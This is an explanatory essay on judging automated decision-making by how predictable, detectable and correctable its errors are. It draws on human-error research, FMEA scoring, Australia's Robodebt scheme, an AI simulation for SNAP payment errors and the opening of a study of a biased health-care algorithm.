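# How predictable, detectable and correctable errors are, as tests for automating decisions

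## Three tests besides the error rate

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, whether a scan shows a tumour or when a car should brake. Some of this software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but much of the newer software uses machine learning to derive rules from past examples. Debates about whether to automate a decision usually focus on the error rate, which is the share of decisions that are wrong. If people err in 5% of cases and the machine errs in 2%, the machine looks better.

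Three tests cover what an error rate leaves out. *Anticipability* is how well people can predict which cases a decider will get wrong, and in what way. *Detectability* is how likely an error is to be noticed, by whom, and how soon. *Correctability* is how fully people can undo a noticed error for the person affected and remove its cause for later cases. A *lasting error* is one that remains after all checks and corrections.

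### The tests applied to a parking fine

An automated system's mistakes can be easier to predict than a person's. For example, a car park that fines drivers for staying longer than two hours might replace the attendant who writes the tickets with cameras that read number plates at the entrance and exit. If a driver visits in the morning and again in the afternoon, and the cameras miss her plate when she first leaves and when she returns, the software might pair her first entry with her last exit and compute a stay of seven hours. An engineer can predict before the first fine goes out that this mistake will affect people who visit twice in a day. The attendant's mistakes, such as misreading his watch when he is tired or letting off a neighbour, are harder to foresee.

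Wrongly issued fines are easier to detect here than missed ones. A driver fined for a stay she never made has good reason to notice and complain, but one who overstayed and got no letter has no reason to tell anyone, so the operator never hears of the missed fine. The missed fine is a *silent error*, one that takes effect without any warning that something is wrong.

Correction has two parts, correcting the individual decision and removing the cause of the error, and an operator can do one without the other. Cancelling the fine corrects one decision, completely if the driver has not yet paid, but less completely if a debt collector has already called at her house. Removing the cause means changing the software so that it checks for a second visit before it issues a fine, which protects every later driver at every site that runs the same program. An operator who refunds everyone who complains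 but leaves the pairing rule alone will go on wrongly fining people who do not complain. Repairing the rule without reviewing old fines leaves the earlier errors uncorrected.

If one program replaces the attendants at forty car parks, it replaces forty different sets of mistakes with *correlated errors*, which are errors that several deciders, or copies of one decider, make in the same cases. The harm from correlated errors can spread widely until someone finds the cause, but the cause is then easy to remove.

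### Research on human error

These ideas are older than machine learning. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, psychologists and engineers studied operator error closely, and several of them concluded that trying to abolish it was the wrong aim. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, Rasmussen and Vicente (1989) traced errors to interference between people's rules and mental models, and to the adjustments by which people learn, rather than to random events that more training or a perfect control panel would remove. They concluded that designers should concentrate on controlling the effects of errors and helping people recover from them.

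*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a state-of-the-art review for a US defence information centre, takes as a premise that tolerating, detecting and recovering from errors matter as much as preventing them. It draws on a 1985 paper in which Jens Rasmussen said that the final frequency of error depends largely on the "observability and reversibility" of its effects. Those two properties are close to detectability and to the first half of correctability. The review also contains an early form of anticipability, since it treats errors as regular consequences of knowledge, workload and surroundings that researchers can study and partly predict.

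The review also describes how an error turns into harm. After a wrong action, there is a *recovery interval* in which someone can still reverse the action before it has any bad effect. If nobody notices the error in time, a first bad outcome follows, and perhaps a further interval in which people can still prevent a worse one. The longer these intervals are, the more error the system tolerates.

Woods and colleagues found that in real and simulated emergencies at nuclear plants, mistaken readings of the situation were corrected mainly by other crew members who arrived with a fresh view. Whether an error is detectable therefore depends on the whole arrangement around the decider. An organisation that replaces one crew member with a machine may keep the same error rate but lose the person who used to catch the errors. By 1994, automation had already made some errors harder to see. The review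 cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses while its computer interface gave staff too little information to recognise the failure. It also describes automatic systems that compensate for a growing fault, so that operators see only mild symptoms until the system can no longer compensate and the process collapses.

A misleading signal can be worse than none. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that an AI system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to repair than one that gives wrong information about the malfunction. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, and the extra gauge added to the operators' confusion.

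More recently, *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) applied the same distinctions to AI products. It reviewed 774 cases of AI in use, 261 of which involved harm, to find features that a team could have spotted before writing any code. It considers separately how severe errors are, how far users expect them, how easily people detect them and how much effort it takes to mitigate them. It notes that errors that are hard to detect can have more serious consequences even when they are rare. A step counter's miscounts are also hard to detect, but they matter so little that nobody needs to detect them.

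In one comparison, Saxena and colleagues examine two systems that make nearly the same prediction but differ in how correctable their errors are. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, built both to estimate from public administrative records whether a child will end up in foster care. Staff use one to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A false alarm there can contribute to the separation of a family, and a miss can leave a child in danger. The other identifies parents of newborns to whom the county might offer help. Parents can decline an offer prompted by a false alarm, and families the model misses can still use services open to everyone. Saxena and colleagues conclude that moderate accuracy is enough for offering help but far from enough for investigations. They base this conclusion on their reading of the two designs, not on measured outcomes. Their harm cases also come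 largely from databases of reported incidents, which are bound to underrepresent errors that nobody noticed.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have long rated how hard a failure is to detect separately from how often it happens. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: how severe the effect would be, how often the cause occurs, and how hard it is to detect. A 10 for detection means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the fault. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), FMEA dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s.

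A list may have hundreds of entries, so the team has to rank them. The traditional method multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. A dangerous fault that is rare but hard to detect, with severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 8, gets 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. An equally dangerous fault that is more common but easy to detect, with scores of 9, 5 and 2, gets 9 × 5 × 2 = 90. The rarer fault ranks higher because the checks would probably miss it.

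Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that products have a meaning only for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as lengths or probabilities. He counts 1,000 combinations of scores that give only 120 distinct products, so very different faults tie. For example, two of the faults that score 360 are a safety hazard and a flaw in fit and finish. The hazard strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three, and engineers have a fair chance of catching it at the design stage. The flaw is just as common, but they cannot catch it at that stage. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that small changes in the scores have very uneven effects on the product. Raising one score from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the product when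 the other two scores are 1, and 100 when they are both 10.

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, had already played down fixed thresholds for the risk priority number in its 2009 standard. The larger change came on 3 June 2019, when the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States (AIAG, 2019) announced a joint handbook with the VDA, the German car industry's association. The handbook replaces the risk priority number with tables of "Action Priority", a change also described in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) from the VDA's quality centre, VDA QMC. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) introduced Action Priority too, but Barsalou notes that it lets engineers choose between the two methods.

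The new method replaces multiplication with a table, in which the team looks up its three scores to find a rating of high, medium or low. If the rating is high, the team must make an improvement or explain in writing why the present controls are enough. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. Barsalou compares a threat to life scored 10, 6 and 2 with a barely noticeable flaw scored 2, 6 and 10. Both products are 120, but the table rates the first fault high and the second low. The rare hidden fault with scores of 9, 2 and 8 also rates high. When he ran 10,000 simulated combinations of scores through both methods, acting on every high and medium rating required as many improvements as acting on every product of 100 or more. Simulated scores are weak evidence about real products, but the result suggests that the new method changed which faults get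 attention more than it changed the amount of work.

How much weight detection should get is still a judgement. Wheeler would sort faults by severity first, then by occurrence, and use detection only to break ties. This reverses the ranking in the example above, putting the common visible fault ahead of the rare hidden one. FMEA also has no separate scale for correctability. It was designed with a factory in mind, one that wants to catch a bad part before a customer gets it, but someone who decides on benefit claims or diagnoses also needs to know what happens after a mistake has reached a person.

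### Counting lasting errors

Probabilities, unlike ranks, can be multiplied. If a decider handles *N* cases with error rate *e*, if people find a share *d* of the errors, and if they reverse a share *c* of those they find, the number of lasting errors is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d* × *c*).

In an invented case with 100,000 decisions, people err in 5% of them, or 5,000. Claimants and colleagues find 80% of these errors (4,000), and the office reverses 95% of those found (3,800), which leaves 1,200 uncorrected. A machine errs in only 2% of the decisions, or 2,000. People find 30% of these errors (600) and reverse 90% of those found (540), which leaves 1,460 uncorrected. The machine therefore makes fewer than half as many errors as people do but leaves about a fifth more errors uncorrected.

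Such a wide gap in detection is an assumption, but it could arise in ordinary ways. The machine's mistakes may look plausible, and the staff who check its output may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The machine could match the people without the gap closing completely. With everything else unchanged, it would do so if staff and claimants found about 44% of its errors, or if its error rate fell to about 1.6%.

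The calculation so far leaves out anticipability. Suppose that 60% of the machine's errors fall within a recognisable 10% of cases, such as claims from claimants with several jobs. The office sends those 10,000 cases to people and leaves the other 90,000 to the machine. People err in 5% of their cases, making 500 errors, of which 120 remain uncorrected if the rates of detection and reversal are the same as before. The machine makes the remaining 40% of its errors, or 800, of which 584 remain uncorrected. The total is 704 uncorrected errors, fewer than if either people or the machine decided every case.

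| | People decide all | Machine decides all | Recognisable 10% goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Found | 4,000 | 600 | 640 |
| Reversed | 3,800 | 540 | 596 |
| Lasting | 1,200 | 1,460 | 704 |

The last column is based on the assumption that people err no more often in the routed cases than in the rest. That may well be false, since cases that confuse a machine can also confuse a clerk. Even so, if the office still found and reversed human errors at the old rates, people could err in about a quarter of the routed cases before the mixed arrangement did worse than leaving everything to people, and in more than a third before it did worse than leaving everything to the machine.

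The harder condition is recognising the troublesome cases beforehand. Sometimes a visible feature marks them, such as the several jobs. The machine's stated confidence could also mark them, if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This property is called *confidence ranking*, and routing depends mostly on it. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. A machine that reports 98% confidence in every case, and is right in 98% of them, is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't help the office choose which cases to send to a person.

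The formula covers one round of decisions, but removing a cause of errors reduces them only in later rounds. Suppose people examine the 600 errors they found in the machine's work and trace half of all its mistakes to a single misread field, and an engineer fixes the misreading. The machine then makes 1,000 errors in the next 100,000 decisions, and 730 of them last at the same rates of detection and correction. The people's errors in the example have no such single cause to fix, so their error rate stays the same. Over two rounds, the machine leaves 2,190 lasting errors and the people leave 2,400, although the machine left more in the first round.

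### The objection from expected harm

Someone trained in economics or decision theory may find these tests unnecessary. Expected harm is the badness of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. An unnoticed error does more harm than one that someone reverses the next day, so a proper sum already gives it more weight. Detectability and correctability are then inputs to a single figure, which is enough to compare two deciders.

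The invented case partly supports the objection, because a count of lasting errors is crude. It treats the 3,800 human errors that the office reversed as harmless, when each may have meant weeks without money. If a reversed error does a tenth of the harm of a lasting one, the people's errors total 1,200 + 380 = 1,580 units of harm and the machine's total 1,460 + 54 = 1,514, so the machine is ahead again. It is ahead whenever a reversed error does more than about 8% of the harm of a lasting one. Sending the recognisable cases to people is still the best arrangement by a wide margin, at about 764 units.

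Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes a related argument about law. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) imagines software that can write judicial opinions and asks on what terms a country should accept it as a judge. He argues that we should judge the output and ignore the method. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human performers all carry out ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which came from the program. If the program does at least as well as the average performer, he would accept it as an adequate substitute. For questions of law, the panel rates the opinions by how persuasive it finds them. Volokh says in a footnote that this is a form of utilitarianism about choosing judges, though the panel may use any moral theory to decide which results are good.

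One reply is that an ideal sum would include the share of errors that people notice and the share they reverse, but an accuracy test on past cases measures only the error rate. Woods and colleagues cite Rasmussen's observation that incident reports count only the errors that nobody caught in time. A comparison of a machine's test score with an office's incident log therefore matches the machine's errors before correction with human errors after correction. On this view, the principle is right but the missing numbers are needed, and some researchers have begun to collect them for AI agents, systems that take actions toward a goal with limited human involvement.

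Volokh's contest would not supply them. A panel that rates opinions by persuasiveness is poorly equipped to notice one that is persuasive but wrong, which is the silent error in his courtroom. Volokh acknowledges that an opinion might convince at first and later prove unsound. He also grants that the reasons in a machine's opinion need not match the process inside the program that produced the result. The written reasons may therefore be of little use in finding the cause of a mistake. He replies that human judges cannot reliably say why they decided as they did, either.

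A track record can also miss rare disasters. Suppose one decider wrongs 1,000 people every year, and another wrongs nobody in most years but has a 1-in-50 chance each year of wronging 50,000 at once. Both have an expected harm of 1,000 people a year, but the second has about a 90% chance of wronging nobody in five years, so an average computed from experience would usually leave out the disaster. Similarly, a trial of ten tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 1,000 cases. Showing with 95% confidence that a fault is rarer than that takes roughly 3,000 cases in which it doesn't appear.

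Correlated errors produce such lopsided records and are also harder to repair. An appeals office that can handle 1,000 complaints a year cannot handle 50,000 in a month, so the same mistake is harder to correct when it occurs many times at once. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that systems with parts that are tightly linked and interact in complex ways will eventually fail in ways their operators cannot understand. If that is right, some failures will be missing from the sum because nobody thought of them. Critics of the theory point to organisations that have run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident.

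Volokh acknowledges that an AI judge could fail in odd ways. It might learn to favour certain words that happened to appear in winning briefs in the past, and lawyers who discovered this could exploit it. He responds that human judges have weaknesses too, and that some take bribes. That is true, but lawyers could exploit a glitch in a shared program in every courtroom that uses it, whereas a bribe influences only one judge.

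The remaining reply would apply even if no data were missing. Suppose a machine leaves 1,100 lasting errors where people left 1,200, but nobody can appeal against its decisions. The machine is better by that count. A person affected by one of the 1,100 errors can still say that the office owed her a chance to show it was wrong, and telling her that a hundred strangers are better off does not answer her. European and British law on automated decisions gives this claim some legal force. Someone who judges by expected harm can count the loss of an appeal as another harm. The two sides then disagree only about whether a large enough benefit to other people entitles the office to leave her without a remedy. Anyone who judges by expected harm must accept that it does, while those who regard redress as a right deny it.

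This argument does not favor human deciders simply for being human. A machine whose operator runs a quick and fair appeal meets the claim to redress better than a clerk whose decisions nobody reviews. The argument also does little for people who never learn that a decision went wrong, because they have no reason to use their right to redress.

### The charge of a double standard

Another complaint is that people ask these questions about machines but seldom about each other. In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues examined a version of this complaint about transparency, asking whether critics expect algorithms to give explanations that no human official could. There is evidence that people would fail a strict test of explanation. Williams and Yampolskiy cite experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, in which the left hemisphere confidently produced false explanations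 for actions that the right had started.

Volokh would compare a machine with the average performer it would replace. In his view, self-driving cars need only match ordinary drivers, and a machine candidate for the Supreme Court should be compared with the experienced appellate judges who usually get the job. He thinks the machine has the advantage on prejudice, and expects its biases to be easier to anticipate and correct. A tester can give a program the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one, have it forget the first run, and adjust it if the results differ without a convincing reason. Nobody can reliably do that with a human judge. Testers still have to think of the right comparison, and Volokh admits that some biases may be too subtle to find.

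There are good reasons to ask more of a machine than of a person. Its errors can repeat in every office that installs it, and existing safeguards were developed around human mistakes. Pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers, and crew members check one another, because people in aviation learned over many years how humans mishear and forget. Woods and colleagues found that such cross-checks were only partly successful when one of the parties was cockpit automation. In a system like that, a machine with the same error rate as a person may well leave more errors uncorrected, because nobody has yet built checks that suit it. This reason for caution weakens as people learn how the machine fails and build those checks.

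Using the same formula to measure lasting errors holds the machine and the clerks to the same standard, even when the machine comes out worse. In the invented case, the machine loses the first comparison when people find 30% of its errors but would win if they found 45%. An office applies a double standard if it demands a detection rate from the firm that sells the machine but has never tried to measure the rate for its own staff.

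## Robodebt: a foreseen error that took years to correct

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to claim back welfare payments. Its main error was easy to foresee, and government lawyers raised it before the scheme began. The public noticed the error within months of the full launch, yet the government kept making it for almost three more years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, established how that happened.

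### How the scheme raised a debt

Under Australian law, income support depends on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a given fortnight gets help then, even if she earned well earlier in the year. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, and employers separately reported each worker's pay to the tax office. The commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme turned a difference between the two records into a debt:

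1. Software compared the pay that employers had reported for a year with the income that the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the job. Employers did not have to give exact dates, so the period was often the whole year.
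4. Where the averaged income implied a lower benefit than the person had received, the software treated the difference as an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the money and could add a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

Suppose, with invented rates, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar of earnings reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. Her job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this, and correctly receives A$500 each time.

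Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that income would get only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, or A$5,525 altogether. The penalty raises the demand to A$6,077.50, and she has to prove that she in fact owes nothing.

The same calculation would have been right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, or for this woman if her employer had given the exact dates of her job. The rule went wrong when earnings varied within the period over which the software spread them.

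### Warnings before the launch

Many people claim benefits because their work is irregular, so a rule that fails for irregular earners is badly suited to a welfare system. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that experts had long known that recipients often lack stable earnings.

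The government also had specific warnings. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about the plan, and they questioned whether averaging was consistent with the law. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* dates their advice to November 2014. Policy advice given at the same time added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the budget proposal stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal later that month.

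Trials in 2015 then showed the department roughly how often the software would use the rule. Only about 40% of people made contact after getting a letter, and those who didn't had their income averaged. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 76% of the people in the online scheme, 99,404 in all.

The department therefore had enough information to predict that the rule would wrong people with irregular work by claiming debts they did not owe. It could have sent these people to its staff, as the office in the invented case did with its recognisable 10%. Instead, it removed staff from cases they had previously handled.

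### Why recipients could not see the mistake

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two records was only a reason to look at a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. The new scheme's predicted savings depended on avoiding most of this work. In September 2016, the department expanded the scheme from a limited release with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files officers had previously reviewed in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

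Recipients of Robodebt notices often could not tell whether the demand was wrong, although a mistaken demand for money is normally easy to notice, as in the case of the driver fined for a stay she never made. The notices did not explain how the debt had been calculated. They concerned earnings from as long as five years before, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some letters went to old addresses, and many people first heard of a debt from a collector. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The commission concluded that some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe; they had little to alert them to the error.

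So many letters went out that the general fault became conspicuous. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many reports of debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the minister to explain how averaging produced these errors. The public had detected the fault about four months after the full launch.

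The department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix practical problems but kept using averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal departments, opened an inquiry. Officials at first gave him only new legal advice, which accepted averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 document and falsely told him that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017, he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made the error harder to correct.

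### Appeals that corrected one debt at a time

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the commission counted 431 cases from 2016 onwards in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had relied on averaging, and 114 others in which it accepted averaging. A minister, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, put the first figure at 424.

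On either count, the tribunal rejected averaging in nearly four-fifths of these decisions. But the government raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and there was only about one such decision for every thousand of them. Others found their old payslips and got a debt changed without appealing, which also left the rule in place.

The department carried out the tribunal's orders in individual cases by obtaining better evidence of income, but otherwise ignored its reasoning. It could have settled the question by appealing to a higher level of the tribunal, but it didn't. First-level decisions were not published, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's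 *Learning from merits review* (2024) cites the commission's explanation that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and drawing general lessons from them.

In a 2018 decision, a tribunal member drew on an article by Terry Carney, a former member who had ruled against averaging in 2017. The decision led the Department of Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice. In August 2018, the firm sent draft advice that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

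In 2019, a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt, because her fortnightly income had not been constant. Emails described in InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) show that the department chose to recalculate her debt to zero and hope the case would end, rather than defend the method and get a ruling. Correcting her debt helped the department avoid a judgment that would have applied to everyone else's.

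In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government then settled a second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019, five years after the first legal advice, it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

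### Refunds, compensation and findings about officials

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a class action on behalf of recipients, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The government had already announced that it would refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts.

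These totals do not show how often the software miscalculated what a person owed. Every debt based only on averaging lacked a legal basis, but some recipients had probably been overpaid, and nobody established how many. An evaluation that waited for a reliable error rate could have missed the most serious fault, which was visible in the rule itself.

Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million. He thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the minister that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence, and recipients appealed against the settlement. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement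 in Australian history. Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers administering the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who ask for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost twelve years after the full launch. Money cannot undo all of the harm. Justice Beach wrote that many documented deaths were connected to Robodebt claims, and the settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

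The commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), whose *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions from its inquiry were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

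### Whether the software was to blame

These findings support the objection that Robodebt was a failure of officials and of law, and reveals little about machines. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, argues in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that the machine did not fail, but that people failed by giving it a task beyond its abilities. The lawyer Raymond Sun points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that the scheme was not technically an AI system. It applied fixed rules, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand.

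The reply is right about the source of the error. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still used the tax data to raise a debt when the recipient did not respond. A clerk following that procedure would have wronged the woman in the example just as the software did.

Automation still changed the outcome, because it let the department apply the instruction to 20,000 people a week without paying anyone to look at their files. An officer who telephoned an employer would often have learned when the job ended, but the software did not include this step. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's finding that the software's rules would stay in place until a person changed them.

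The rule's simplicity also makes the case more worrying for anyone who wants to automate decisions with AI. Lawyers could see that the calculation conflicted with the statute, and the government could end the error by deciding to stop, yet it took five years. A machine-learning system that wronged the same people might have given lawyers no single calculation to challenge. An organisation that expects to save money from an error, or fears the embarrassment of admitting it, may leave it in place even when it is easy to fix. How correctable an error is therefore depends partly on whether someone outside the organisation can force it to act.

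To address this problem, the commission recommended that departments publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In the United States, an audit of that kind led to the repair of a biased health-care algorithm. The commission also called for important first-level tribunal rulings to be published and for a system to bring them to senior officials. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, in its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

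Stronger rights for individuals, such as the European and British rights to contest an automated decision, would not have been enough, since recipients could already appeal and often won. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than they deal with the structural causes of such harm. A later dispute supports his concern. In August 2024, a tribunal decision cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating another group of debts. The Ombudsman notes that two months later the department announced it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead.

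### Using AI to find errors before payment

Robodebt treated a mismatch between two records as proof. An AI system could instead treat it as a lead for staff to check, much as the department's compliance officers did before 2015. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a similar arrangement for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income American households buy food. The AI system in that simulation looks for errors made by caseworkers and applicants.

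States have a new reason to want such a system. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its residents' food benefits. The rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of all benefits. Robodebt, by contrast, looked only for overpayments.

The simulation concerns a second check that takes place after a caseworker has assessed an application but before the household receives anything. This is the recovery interval that Woods and colleagues described. Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of directing the reviewers:

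- A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones.
- A language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.
- Reviewers check the flags first, in order of risk, and then search cases that have no flags.

Chohlas-Wood started from errors that government auditors had found in a random sample of real cases. The risk model was trained on data from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, and the simulation used cases from 2024. Without running a language model, he assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, that 80% of its flags would be real errors, and that a reviewer would correct 80% of the real errors flagged.

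If 100 errors leave a trace, the AI flags 80 of them and adds 20 false flags. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag, or 500 minutes, and correct 64 errors. The other 36 remain, as does every error that leaves no trace, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer working without a flag needs ten minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

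He studied 48 states and the District of Columbia, 27 of which started at or above the 6% threshold. Risk scores alone brought 25 of those 27 below it, AI flags alone brought 19, and the combination brought 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combination. In Massachusetts, correcting every error that AI flags alone could detect did not bring the state down to the threshold.

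Detection and correction are separate steps in the simulation, so Chohlas-Wood could vary one and hold the other fixed. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions fall below 6%.

| Assumption | AI flags alone | Flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of traceable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all traceable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
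| Reviewers correct all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| Fewer kinds of error leave a trace | 14 | 25 |
| More kinds of error leave a trace | 27 | 27 |

With AI flags alone, the kinds of error the AI can detect matter more than how reliably it flags them. In the combined arrangement, weak correction is slightly more harmful than weak detection. Reviewers may still find an error the AI missed if the case has no flags, but they do not search a case again after dealing with its flags.

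How much cheaper the combination is depends heavily on how often ordinary searches are assumed to succeed. If they succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, using risk scores alone costs only about 2.8 times as much as the combination. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions in every variation Chohlas-Wood tried, but these results all rest on assumptions about how well AI and reviewers would perform.

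The simulation also assumes that each false flag takes up only five minutes and never leads a reviewer to change a correct benefit. Staff with automation bias might make such changes, or might ask an applicant for documents she cannot find, which would bring back part of Robodebt's burden of proof. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that he did not measure delays, extra paperwork or wrongful refusals. He recommends first comparing AI flags with human assessments, then running pilots that record those effects alongside payment errors.

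## A biased health-care algorithm found by audit

Robodebt's fault was visible in its rule, yet the government took years to stop applying the rule. Researchers found a much less visible fault, a bias, in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. They traced the bias to one design choice and, with the manufacturer, tested a change that removed most of it. The case is strong evidence that a machine's errors can be easier to find and correct than a person's, although the audit depended on conditions that are rarely met.

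### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

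The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It does not use race. The quantity an algorithm learns to predict is called its *label*. Cost is a convenient label because insurers record every payment and sicker people generally cost more. But cost also depends on how much care people can get. Suppose two patients are equally ill with diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot take time off work and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient ahead of the second for extra help.

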